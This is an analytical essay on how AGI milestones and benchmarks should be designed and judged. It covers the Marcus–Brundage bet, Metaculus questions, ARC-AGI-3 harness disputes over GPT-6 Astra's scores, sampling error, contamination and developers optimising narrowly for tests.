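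Marcus had proposed most of the tasks in two essays, written in 2023 and 2024, about AGI and about intelligence matching that of leading humans. He and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because they didn't want the bet to depend on advances in hardware or on robotics, which Brundage had followed less closely. They describe four of the remaining ten tasks as things one might expect of ordinary adults, two as expert work, and four as the limit of what the most proficient people can do.

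A panel that both men accept will decide, with "broad discretion". The judges may consult anyone and take months to decide. They must judge whether a task was technically feasible at modest cost by the deadline, so a task doesn't fail just because nobody saw a commercial reason to try it. They may also decide how general the successful systems are, since ten separate systems wouldn't count.

The table lists the tasks from most to least decidable and gives each task's number in the bet. The order is a judgement, and the middle rows could easily be arranged differently.

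| No. | Task | What judges can check | What they have to weigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Convert published mathematical proofs into a form that software can verify | Whether a proof checker accepts all 20 of 20 | Which papers to use, and whether the formal statement matches the original theorem |
| 5 | Write cogent, persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | Whether every cited case exists | Persuasiveness |
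| 4 | Learn the basics of almost any new video game in minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Time played and puzzles solved | Which games to use, and what "the basics" are |
| 6 | Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by working with a non-expert | Length and test results | How hard the program must be, and how much testing is enough |
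| 3 | Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, up to *New York Times* standard, without obvious fabrications | Facts, against reliable sources | Engagement and quality |
| 2 | Read new mainstream novels and answer questions about plot, character and motive, including what the text only implies | Answers about events | Answers about meaning |
| 1 | Watch a new mainstream film, follow the twists, know when to laugh, summarise it without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about it | Answers about events | Humour and interpretation |
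| 9 | Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries with little or no human involvement | Often, whether the result is correct | Importance, and how much the humans did |
| 8 | Write Oscar-calibre screenplays, again almost unaided | Very little beyond who wrote them | Quality |
| 7 | Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction, again almost unaided | Very little beyond who wrote them | Quality |

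Task 10 is the most decidable because Marcus and Brundage tightened it. The main text asks for "arbitrary" proofs, but after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, they added a footnote limiting the test to 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. Each paper may rely only on results that formal libraries already contain or that a judge could trace back to those libraries in a limited number of extra pages. The footnote leaves the page limit to be announced. Judges can still leave most of the checking to a proof checker, a program that tests each logical step.

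Task 6 is less precise than it looks, because the number of lines it specifies does little to determine how hard the program is to write. A reader commenting on Marcus and Brundage's post pointed out that an operating system kernel is far harder to write than a copy of Substack, and that 10,000 lines can hold hundreds of times as much logic in one programming language as in another.

Answers about films and novels are harder to grade when people disagree about the work. Another reader had argued with people who had seen *The Sound of Music* more than five times about how sympathetic to the Nazis the Baroness is meant to be. Marcus replied that as a judge he would accept "hard to say", followed by considerations on each side. That is sensible, but what counts as a correct answer then depends partly on the judge's own opinion.

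For the books and screenplays, a reader suggested a blind comparison in which judges read unfamiliar texts, some by AI and some by prize-winners. The AI would pass if the judges grouped one of its texts with the prize-winning ones. This would be a large improvement, because judges who don't know which texts are by AI can't mark them down for that reason. The test would still need rules for how many texts the AI may submit and how many judges must group one of them with the prize-winning texts.

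Broad discretion probably suits two people who trust each other to choose fair judges. They don't have to foresee every odd case, and the panel can ignore a technicality. But two competent panels could disagree about the same screenplay in 2028, so most of the bet is not decidable in the strict sense.

### Where the bet stood in 2026

On 2 September 2026, the day before Astra came out, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that the number of tasks solved was "approximately zero". He made a similar remark on launch day, but he had no early access to the model and called his comments that day very tentative. Neither statement is a count for Astra, and nobody appears to have published one since.

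Marcus is also a party to the bet, and he seems to have been counting demonstrated successes. The bet requires only feasibility, so the final verdict could still include several passes despite a count of zero in September.

Most of the relevant news since then has been mathematical. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in November, AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Other results from the same ten days included a candidate framework for quantising gravity.

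The Riemann hypothesis seems important enough for task 9, but judges would still have to decide whether a proof is a "scientific discovery" at all, since there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics. They would also have to decide how much the humans did, because the task allows little or no human involvement and VentureBeat reports that researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. And a proof that confirms what most mathematicians already believed may not shift a paradigm until people use its methods elsewhere. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) made a similar point about the large batch of results that OpenAI had released in October. He knew of no direct practical implications, but had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could do many things with them. Judges who have to rule soon after 2027 may therefore have to predict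 a discovery's influence more than observe it.

The evidence on task 10 is more direct. Systems that produce machine-verified proofs of famous conjectures are clearly good at formal mathematics. The closest match to the task is probably the Navier–Stokes work in September, when Astra formalised a proof that a different OpenAI model had found. But OpenAI chose that proof, whereas the bet requires a system to formalise 20 out of 20 proofs from different fields. A system that succeeds with 95 per cent of papers would pass all 20 only 36 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for one that succeeds with 99 per cent. The result therefore depends heavily on the failure rate, which Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, listed among the things missing from OpenAI's October report. He thought the system might be a real step towards AGI, or might have "no generality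 whatsoever" outside fields where software can check the answers.

Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that Litt conceded a related wager in 2026 over whether AI could write a mathematics paper worthy of a prestigious journal.

Even if the judges eventually award tasks 9 and 10, Brundage would need six of the other eight. If tasks 7 and 8, the books and the screenplays, both fail, he needs all of tasks 1 to 6. With an independent 90 per cent chance on each, he would have only a 53 per cent chance of getting them all. Tasks 7 and 8 are also likely to fail together, since whatever keeps an AI from writing a great novel probably keeps it from writing a great film, so one weakness could account for both of the failures the bet allows.

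### Does the bet ask for more than AGI?

Readers objected within days that a Pulitzer, an Oscar and a Nobel are beyond nearly everyone. One put the bar above 99 per cent of people, and another put it above 99.99999 per cent. Forrester shares this complaint and also accused independent critics of moving the goalposts for AGI.

The charge of moving goalposts doesn't fit the bet, which was made 20 months before Astra and eight months before Forrester's own definition. Forrester makes a stronger point in noting that Marcus also helped write a different definition, the 2025 scheme from Hendrycks's team, which requires only the abilities of a well-educated adult. When Huang said AGI had arrived, Marcus cited the harder of the two.

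The bet's terms partly answer the complaint about difficulty. Marcus and Brundage wrote that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence of generality, not that AGI requires eight. This leaves open the possibility that a system could succeed on fewer and still be AGI, just as a person can run without being able to win an Olympic marathon.

The eight-of-ten rule doesn't leave enough room for failure on the hardest tasks, because three tasks require prize-calibre work and the rule allows only two failures. A system that could do everything on the list that an ordinary adult can do, match the experts at law and programming, and formalise all 20 proofs would score seven and fall short. No human being would come close to eight either, so the rule in effect compares the system with the best of humanity taken together.

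A win for Brundage would therefore be good evidence of AGI, and a win for Marcus would be weak evidence against it. A milestone at the level of ordinary adults and experts could use the same list but require six of the ten tasks, which a system could complete without winning any prizes.

### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus, a forecasting site, has asked since 2020 when AGI will arrive, and it uses a pass-all rule in two versions. The weaker one asks for the first "weakly general" AI system. As *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* describes it, the question has four parts that a typical college-educated person could complete easily:

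- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award in an annual chatbot contest
- score at least 90 per cent on a Winograd Schema Challenge, a multiple-choice test of sentences that are ambiguous without knowledge of the world
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play, using only the screen and the standard controls.

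The stronger question asks for the first general AI system, and its four parts are much harder:

- reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which hostile judges can send text, images and audio
- assemble a complicated model car, a 1:8 scale Ferrari, from written instructions when given suitable robotic hardware
- average 90 per cent on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, with at least 75 per cent in each subject
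- solve at least 90 per cent of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, on the first try.

In both versions, one unified system has to do everything. The MMLU part is a good compromise between the rules for combining tasks. The average measures overall strength, and the floor of 75 per cent in each subject stops a system from offsetting a very low score in law with a very high one in physics.

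In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, wrote that AI had met three of the weaker question's four parts and that only the Atari game was left. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he reasoned that GPT-4.5 had passed an equivalent Turing test, GPT-3 had done the Winograd sentences and GPT-4 had done the SAT. Because these are three different models, a rule that requires one system to pass everything would count their successes only if a single system repeated all three.

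The Metaculus community had expected the weaker version to be met sooner. Its forecast was once 18 October 2025, according to *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a question on a prediction market. Traders on that market at one point put the chance of success by the end of the year at 29 per cent. One trader bet on no because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a single system, the two obstacles that remain in Mollick's tally. No developer appears to have announced a system that meets all four parts of the stronger question.

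The Loebner criterion has aged worst because the contest last ran in 2019 and nobody ever won the silver prize. Somebody now has to decide what "the type that would win" means, including how long the conversations last and how skilled the judges are. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that this criterion was the hardest of the four because it was the only one in which an opponent actively tries to make the system fail. That was a good reason, but by Mollick's account AI still met the Loebner criterion before the Atari one.

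A recent model may well have seen the multiple-choice and programming questions in training, since developers have had MMLU since 2020 and APPS since 2021. The 1984 Atari game may remain unpassed mainly because no company gains much from running it. Fable and Astra play other games so well that it would be surprising if this one were their last obstacle to weak generality. With a pass-all rule, a single part that nobody attempts can delay the verdict for years. An author can reduce this risk by naming someone to run every part and by saying in advance what replaces a contest that closes.

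### Luck and repeated attempts

Even a test made up of well-chosen tasks sometimes gives the wrong verdict, because it contains only a sample of the tasks a system might have to do. A system's true rate is the share of all those tasks it would pass. If a milestone requires passing 80 out of 100 tasks, a system with a true rate of 75 per cent should fail. But its score varies with the selection of tasks, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.75 × 0.25), or about 4.3 tasks, so it will reach 80 by luck about 15 per cent of the time.

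If the developer gets three independent attempts and needs only one pass, the chance of a false pass rises to about 38 per cent. With ten attempts it is about 80 per cent. The chance also rises when different companies make the attempts, which can happen if the milestone only requires that "an AI system" pass. If five companies each submit a 75 per cent system once, there is a 55 per cent chance that at least one of them passes.

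The figures above apply when each attempt uses a fresh sample of tasks. Repeating the test on the same 100 tasks helps a system less, because it tends to fail the same ones again.

A larger test helps a great deal. With 400 tasks and a bar of 320, the 75 per cent system passes about 1 per cent of the time on one attempt and 3 per cent over three. The number of tasks needed is roughly

n = z² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

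where p is the true rate of the system that ought to fail, d is the gap between p and the bar, and z depends on how much risk of a false pass the author will accept. For a risk of 5 per cent, z is 1.64. With p = 0.75 and d = 0.05 the formula gives about 200, and an exact calculation gives about 220 because scores come in whole tasks. If the author allows three attempts and wants the same 5 per cent risk overall, each attempt can carry a risk of only 1.7 per cent, and the test needs about 350 tasks.

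The gap d matters most because the formula squares it. A test with a bar of 80 per cent needs more than 1,100 tasks to keep out a system whose true rate is 78 per cent instead of 75. No test of practical size can reliably separate 79.9 per cent from 80, so an author should decide how far below the bar a system must be for a pass to be a serious mistake, and choose n accordingly. A capable system can also fail by chance, and one with a true rate of 85 per cent fails the 100-task version about 7 per cent of the time.

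The author also has to fix the number of attempts before the first one and require developers to report every attempt, including failures. One way to allow retries while limiting the role of luck is to require a system that passes once to pass again on a fresh sample. The 75 per cent system passes both rounds about 2 per cent of the time, and the 85 per cent system about 87 per cent.

The Marcus–Brundage bet sets a sample size for only one of its ten tasks, the proofs. One of its first readers noticed that "a single fluke", such as one legal brief with no invented cases, might count as a pass. If an AI invents a case in a third of its briefs and its developer submits the best of five, the developer has a better than 99 per cent chance of submitting a clean one. If the judges instead pick 30 subjects and require a clean brief on each, even a system that invents a case in only one brief in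 ten will pass about 4 per cent of the time.

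## What counts as the system being tested

Those calculations assume that one fixed system takes the whole test. But a language model needs a harness to take a test, and somebody has to set its budget and decide whether it may run code. A verdict therefore applies to a model together with its harness, tools, budget and any human help. If a milestone's author doesn't specify these, two careful judges can test the same model and reach opposite verdicts. In September 2026, ARC Prize got very different scores from GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 by changing the harness.

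### How ARC-AGI-3 works

Each ARC-AGI-3 environment is a small turn-based game on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Players get no instructions and have at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. According to ARC Prize's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of them finished it the first time they saw it.

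The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the AI takes a, the level scores (h ÷ a)². An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Unfinished levels score nothing, and later levels count for more. ARC Prize also caps the credit for beating the baseline, but its paper gives two different caps, which the losing party in a bet could use to dispute the result. The text puts the cap at 115 per cent, while the formula squares 1.15 and so puts it at 132 per cent.

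The baseline is roughly the median among people who completed the level, so an average person scores well below 100 per cent. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's game logs that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

Only moves in the game count as actions; reasoning and running code do not. A system with a code interpreter can build its own copy of a game, try a thousand plans there and then make only the winning moves. The human testers had no such tool. The harness therefore affects both the efficiency score and what it measures.

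### The dispute over the harness

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, ARC Prize limited the harness for its official leaderboard to a short prompt and a way of carrying the model's last reply into the next turn. It argued that a future AGI would not need "task-specific external handholding".

ARC Prize's main evidence came from a harness built by Alexis Fox and colleagues at Duke University, which let a model run Python code to search the record of its own moves. On a variant of a game called TR87, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.0 per cent without the harness and 97.1 per cent with it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0.0 per cent either way. ARC Prize concluded that such harnesses do well on games their designers have seen but don't carry over to others.

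The example doesn't quite support that. According to ARC Prize, the designers had worked on three games, and TR87 wasn't one of them. The harness therefore produced a very large gain on one unfamiliar game and none on another, which suggests that it helps on some unfamiliar games but not all.

The Duke team then tested a simpler design in *PRO-LONG* (2026). It gives a coding agent a complete log of what it has seen and done, which the agent can search with code. With the log, the agent scored 18.0 points higher on ARC-AGI-3 than the same agent without it. The log also improved results by up to 2.2 times on NetHack, an old dungeon game unrelated to ARC Prize.

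OpenAI raised a different objection in July. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explained that the official software threw away a model's private reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest messages.

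OpenAI switched on two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off the beginning. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder, François Chollet saw "a potential parity issue" in letting suppliers use different settings, but thought it acceptable if they clearly reported the settings and the cost.

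ARC Prize then tested Astra both ways. Its Standard harness is the same for every supplier and lets the model carry forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness keeps OpenAI's hidden reasoning state between requests and uses compaction. The results below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Adapter |
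|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

With the adapter, Astra scored higher and cost less at every level of effort. With effort set to "none", it reached 96.7 per cent, 34 points above its best standard result. If "none" means that the model did no hidden reasoning, the adapter had no reasoning to preserve, and most of the gain at that setting must have come from keeping the conversation. This is an inference, because ARC Prize didn't report runs with only one of the two features switched on.

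It was also with the adapter that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. On average it used 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level. But it cost much more than human testers. Averaged over the 55 games in the hidden set for testing commercial models, the best adapter run cost about $340 a game and the best standard run about $475. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

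### Comparisons that mixed the two

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, put Astra's 99.9 per cent in a table beside 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 5. According to a footnote, Astra used OpenAI's own harness with two changed settings. The other two figures came from the standard setup.

Many news outlets repeated the comparison without the footnote. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says the site's own launch coverage also left it out, and gives the fair comparison as 62.7 per cent against 7.8, which is still an eightfold rise. Reporting the two conditions separately wasn't hard, since Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, gave both scores and both costs on launch day.

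Even the standard scores aren't perfectly comparable. OpenAI reported the best result at any effort level. ARC Prize tested Astra at six effort levels but Opus 5 at only one, which ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) attributes to a short testing window. Sol's 38.3 per cent with the two settings also can't be safely compared with Astra's 99.9, because Sol played the public games and Astra played the hidden ones. ARC Prize described the public games as the easier set in April, but its current policy describes them as the harder set.

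Opus 5 did far better with other software. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, published by Strands Agents, reports that the model scored 99.95 per cent with the company's toolkit for building AI agents, compared with an official score of 30.16 per cent. The run covered 25 games, the same number as in the public set. A public score is weak evidence on its own, because ARC Prize has released a program that gets 100 per cent on those games by replaying human moves. Strands' agent did at least write its own code, producing 734 scripts.

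ARC Prize's latest results, published on 4 December 2026, still show a gap between harnesses. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with an adapter and 70.3 per cent with the Standard harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5 and 49.8 per cent respectively. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the Standard harness, 81.2 per cent. If a milestone required 80 per cent without naming a harness, Astra and Gemini would each pass with an adapter and fail with the Standard harness.

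The results of ARC Prize's competition for open-source systems, which have to run without internet access, came out the same day. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56 per cent, and the $700,000 Grand Prize remains unclaimed. ARC Prize had used Fox and colleagues' first harness as its example of what not to count, but their paper on searching a complete record with code won first place.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which scored 75.56 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard. It ran an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, on a single graphics processor for nine hours. The agent tested its guesses about a game's rules in short bursts of moves and recorded which guesses it had confirmed or ruled out. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices combined. The entry scored higher than Astra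 did with the Standard harness, although the games and conditions differed. This does not show that Qwen is the more general model, because Frieder had prepared a whole system for this competition and the Standard harness gives a model almost no help.

### Does the harness belong to the system?

There is a good case for counting a model's memory and tools as part of the system being tested. The people in ARC Prize's testing centre remembered their reasoning from one move to the next, so a model that loses its reasoning after each move has a handicap that none of them had. Customers also use models with memory and tools, so a milestone about what AI can do in practice should test them that way.

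The boundary between model and harness can also change over time. ARC Prize expects the best general ideas from harnesses to end up inside the models. Chain-of-thought prompting, for example, began as an outside technique and later became part of OpenAI's o1. A ban on harnesses is also hard to enforce when the model runs on the supplier's computers. Even under its original rule, ARC Prize acknowledged that a model might be using tools there that ARC Prize couldn't see.

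If every supplier brings its own harness, nobody can tell how much of a difference in scores is due to the models. A harness can also contain part of the answer. Someone who knows the games can write good strategies into the instructions, and the score then partly measures that person's intelligence. There is no sign of this in Astra's adapter, which uses documented features that any developer can switch on and that OpenAI says don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3. But outsiders can't read the hidden reasoning state, so they have to trust OpenAI about what is in it.

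ARC Prize now reports both conditions and says that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. The common harness is clearly better for ranking models. But for a milestone about whether any AI system has a capability, it would be odd to fail a system for having a memory. Such a milestone should therefore allow a general harness but not a tailored one, which requires a way to tell them apart.

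### Telling a general harness from a tailored one

Judges can start by freezing the harness and running it on tasks its designers have never seen. They should run the same model with and without it to measure how much the harness adds. If it adds 40 points on the tasks its designers practised on and 35 on new ones, most of its help is general. If it adds only 5 on new ones, most of its help is tailored to the practice tasks. This check needs dozens of new tasks, because the Duke harness would have looked general if tested only on TR87 and useless if tested only on BP35.

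They can then try the harness, unchanged, on a different kind of work. The NetHack result is encouraging for PRO-LONG, but NetHack is still a game, so a gain on bookkeeping or legal research would be much stronger evidence.

Running the harness with other models also helps show how much it contributes. A general harness should help models from several suppliers, and if a much weaker model does almost as well with it as the original model, the harness is probably supplying much of the ability. A supplier's adapter might fail to help other suppliers' models for a legitimate reason, since another company's model may have no use for hidden reasoning in OpenAI's format.

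Removing a harness's parts one at a time can also show what it contributes. In *Continual-ARC* (2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 25.8 per cent of levels in a series of ARC-AGI-3 games by itself and 65.8 per cent with a harness that could store what it learned. When the researchers wiped that store, the model still solved 65.8 per cent. The harness had given the model a better way of playing, but the stored memory had not increased the number of levels solved.

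Reading the code takes less work than any of these experiments, but the designers have to publish it. Any harness for these games needs some instructions about the task. The Strands code, for example, includes an instruction to write the next moves to a file in a certain format. A hint that small bright squares are usually buttons would be different, because it reveals something about how the games work. ARC Prize describes a competition entry from June that had almost exactly that rule. The entry steered exploratory clicks towards small, button-like shapes in rare colours, and it came second. Tufa Labs came first with a deliberately plain harness and reported that hand-crafted tools had made its model worse.

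### Limits on money, tailoring and human help

A large enough budget can let a system pass even with a general harness. ARC Prize tested OpenAI's o3 on the first ARC-AGI benchmark in December 2024. Its report, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, gives scores of 75.7 per cent within a $10,000 limit and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing. If a milestone had required 85 per cent without setting a budget, people would have argued over which result counted.

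ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* still limits the cost of any run on the hidden games for commercial models to $10,000. Its *Leaderboard* has carried a note that it shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. Yet each of the twelve Astra runs in the table cost more than $17,000. The policy refers to the Astra results, so ARC Prize revised it after those runs and kept the limit.

ARC Prize may have paid less than the published figures, because it calculates costs from retail prices and accepts free credits from AI companies. But its policy makes no exception for credits. More likely, the limit dates from the earlier, cheaper benchmarks, since ARC Prize wrote in April that testing a leading model on ARC-AGI-3 cost tens of thousands of dollars. Because the reported costs conflict with the written rule, the loser of a bet that required a score "under ARC Prize's testing policy"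 could have argued that none of the Astra runs qualified.

Marcus and Brundage's bet is much more generous, allowing some tailoring with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. For all ten tasks, that is about $10 million and nearly two years of one person's time. Ten weeks per task is long enough to build a separate harness for each, such as one for legal briefs and another for films. This suits a bet about what AI could feasibly do by the end of 2027, but it suits a test of generality less well, because the human work can hide a system's inability to learn an unfamiliar task.

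The $1 million and $10,000 limits aren't directly comparable because they apply to different things. ARC Prize limits the cost of running a system but, for outside submissions, explicitly sets no limit on what developers spend on training beforehand. An author should limit preparation and running costs separately, because spending on either can produce a pass. For running costs, a limit in dollars per task at public prices on a stated date would work well, because prices change and suppliers give discounts.

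The milestone should limit the hours of human help, both before the test and during it. Someone who restarts a stuck run or chooses the best of five answers is helping, even if they write none of the answer themselves. The simplest rule is to allow no help once the test has begun and to keep a complete log so that judges can check that none was given.

### One system for every task

The Metaculus question uses the phrase "single unified software system" to rule out a collection of specialised programs under one name. The phrase does not cover budgets. The question's examples of what unified means include a system that can explain its reasoning on an exam problem or report on its progress during a game.

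That was a reasonable test when most AI programs did one thing, but almost any chatbot can now talk about its work, even one that passes each request to a different model. A stricter test would require the supplier to submit one package before seeing the tasks. The package could contain several models, but it would have to choose between them itself and attempt every task within the same budget.

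Without such a rule, it is easy to add up the achievements of different systems. Suppose a milestone requires eight tasks out of ten. One model passes tasks 1 to 5 and another passes tasks 4 to 8. Together they pass eight tasks, although each passes only five.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution came from the stronger internal model, while the ARC-AGI-3 score, which measures performance on unfamiliar games, came from Astra with a particular harness. A reader could easily credit both results to one system, but each is evidence only about the system that produced it. OpenAI could combine the two models and submit them as one package, but that package would then have to play the games as well.

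The same thing can happen within a single benchmark. When OpenAI tested Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on a set of health questions for its launch table, it used another Anthropic model, Opus 5, wherever Fable refused to answer. That may be a sensible way to estimate what a customer would get, but for a milestone, the system being tested is the two models together.

### Freezing the version

A package can also change while people are still arguing about it. After ARC Prize published the o3 scores, OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was not the version ARC Prize had tested. OpenAI also warned in the Astra launch post that its test results might differ slightly from ChatGPT's because the instructions and tools aren't the same. According to The Next Web, critics accused Meta in 2025 of publishing Llama 4 results from an internal build.

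Testing an unreleased version can settle whether some AI system had a capability by a certain date, but not whether a product on sale has it, which is probably what a regulator or customer wants to know. The author should say which of these the milestone is about.

Before anyone reveals the tasks, the supplier should give the judges a record of the exact model version, the instructions, the reasoning effort level, the harness code, the tools and the spending limit. The judges can keep a copy of an open model, but they rely on the supplier for access to a closed one, so the rules should require the supplier to keep that version running until the period for objections ends. The judges can then rerun a few randomly chosen tasks to check that the system still behaves as it did.

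Any change to the package makes it a new entry, which must restart the test. This rule is harsh when a test lasts for months, because the supplier may have to fix a security flaw in that time. An exception for urgent repairs is reasonable if the supplier reports each one and the system repeats every task it had already passed.

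## Passing by narrow optimisation, and how tests guard against it

Freezing a system stops the supplier from changing it during a test, but the supplier may already have spent a year preparing it for that test. This narrow optimisation can let the system pass without the broader ability the test was meant to detect. It is a reason to be wary of any high score on a well-known benchmark, because the companies that want the score know a lot about the test.

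### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in 1975, when he wrote about British monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers rely on them for control. Goodhart's law is now usually stated more generally: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

A test score reflects both the ability the test's author cares about and skill at that particular test, such as familiarity with its format. When developers aren't optimising for the test, systems differ little in test-specific skill, so those with higher scores usually have more ability. Once the score becomes a target, developers raise whichever part is easier to raise.

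Suppose test-specific skill averages zero and is unrelated to ability. The best estimate of a system's ability is then roughly

average score + (score − average score) × A ÷ (A + T)

where A is the variance of ability among systems and T is the variance of test-specific skill. If systems average 50 and one of them scores 80, the estimate is 74 when T is a quarter of A, but only 65 when T equals A. A judge looking for an ability of 70 should therefore accept the 80 if test-specific skill varies little, and doubt it if that skill varies as much as ability does.

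Some preparation is ordinary learning. A model that practises on thousands of legal briefs and can then write a good one on an unfamiliar subject has learned to write legal briefs. Judges can check for this by measuring how much of the improvement carries over to new tasks, which is also how they tell a general harness from a tailored one. What counts as new depends on the milestone. An unfamiliar kitchen is new enough for the coffee test, but a test for AGI needs an unfamiliar kind of task.

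Unlike cheating, such as copying the answers, narrow optimisation can stay within a test's rules and happen unintentionally. In The Batch's *New Year Special! Hopes for 2026* (2026), Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, points out that almost all benchmarks use a test set fixed in advance, so developers tune their models to it at least indirectly. Each time engineers keep the higher-scoring version of a model, they also keep whatever features happen to suit that particular test.

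### Test items in the training data

Language models train on enormous amounts of text from the internet, which can include a benchmark's questions and answers. This is called contamination. A model that has seen an item may recall the answer without being able to work it out. If a system's true success rate is p and it already knows the answers to a share c of the items, its expected score is

p + c(1 − p).

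A system that would answer 75 per cent of a test's questions correctly without leaked answers can reach an 80 per cent pass mark if one answer in five has leaked. For a system that would score 40 per cent, two in three would have to leak. A small leak is therefore most likely to change the verdict when a system is already close to the pass mark.

Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI measured the problem in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They wrote more than a thousand new problems to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. Some models' accuracy was up to 8 per cent lower on the new problems, while the leading models at the time did about equally well on both sets. Those models are now out of date, but writing matched new items is still one of the clearest ways to detect contamination.

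The simplest safeguard is not to publish the test items. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models behave on safety tests, keeps its items private for this reason. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the items are good, and many benchmarks have problems. According to Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the research institute Epoch AI published four benchmark reviews in October, grading one benchmark as verified and three as flawed. It didn't have enough information to reach a verdict on four others. A milestone's author can get some of the benefits of both secrecy and openness by letting an independent reviewer read the items in confidence and publishing them after their last use.

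### Close imitations of the test

A developer who never sees the hidden items can still study the published examples, write a program that generates thousands like them, and train a model on the results. The model will then have practised the same kind of task before it is tested on the hidden items. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares training to a benchmark with teaching a high-school student to the SAT.

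Outsiders rarely see a company's training data, but a model's reasoning can provide clues about it. In December 2025, ARC Prize reported that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had referred to colours by the number codes used in ARC-AGI puzzles, although the prompt mentioned neither the codes nor the benchmark. The model had almost certainly trained on a lot of ARC material. This doesn't show that Google was targeting the benchmark, since the public puzzles and discussions of them are easy to find online. It also doesn't show how much the training raised the model's score.

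Keeping test items secret does little to stop models from practising on imitations of them, so organisers also have to change the kind of task. ARC Prize releases a new version of its benchmark roughly once a year, partly to test models on new tasks. The third version replaced static puzzles with games, so a model that had practised on thousands of imitation puzzles had much less of an advantage.

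There is no sharp line between learning to imitate a game designer and learning to work out unfamiliar games. A model that trains on a thousand games by one designer may learn that designer's habits. If the games come from hundreds of designers with different ideas, the model may learn to work out unfamiliar games, which is the ability ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test. To find out which it has learned, judges need games by someone whose work wasn't in the training data.

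### Reporting the best of many variants

A company can also build many versions of a model, test them all and publish only the best score. This has the same effect as allowing repeated attempts, except that outsiders may never learn how many there were.

Shivalika Singh and colleagues documented this practice in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site let some companies test several variants privately and publish only the results they chose. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. The site's operators disputed some of the study's findings.

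Luck alone can give the highest-scoring of 27 variants a large advantage. If every variant has a true success rate of 75 per cent on a 100-task test and their results are independent, the highest score will average about 84, two standard deviations above the mean. Real variants of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the advantage would usually be smaller.

The remedy is to require the company to name one variant before the test and to count every private trial as an attempt. ARC Prize tells companies that its evaluations are "not a development tool" and that they shouldn't expect repeated rounds of feedback. Limiting feedback also protects the hidden tasks, since a developer who sees enough scores can tune a model to a test without reading a question.

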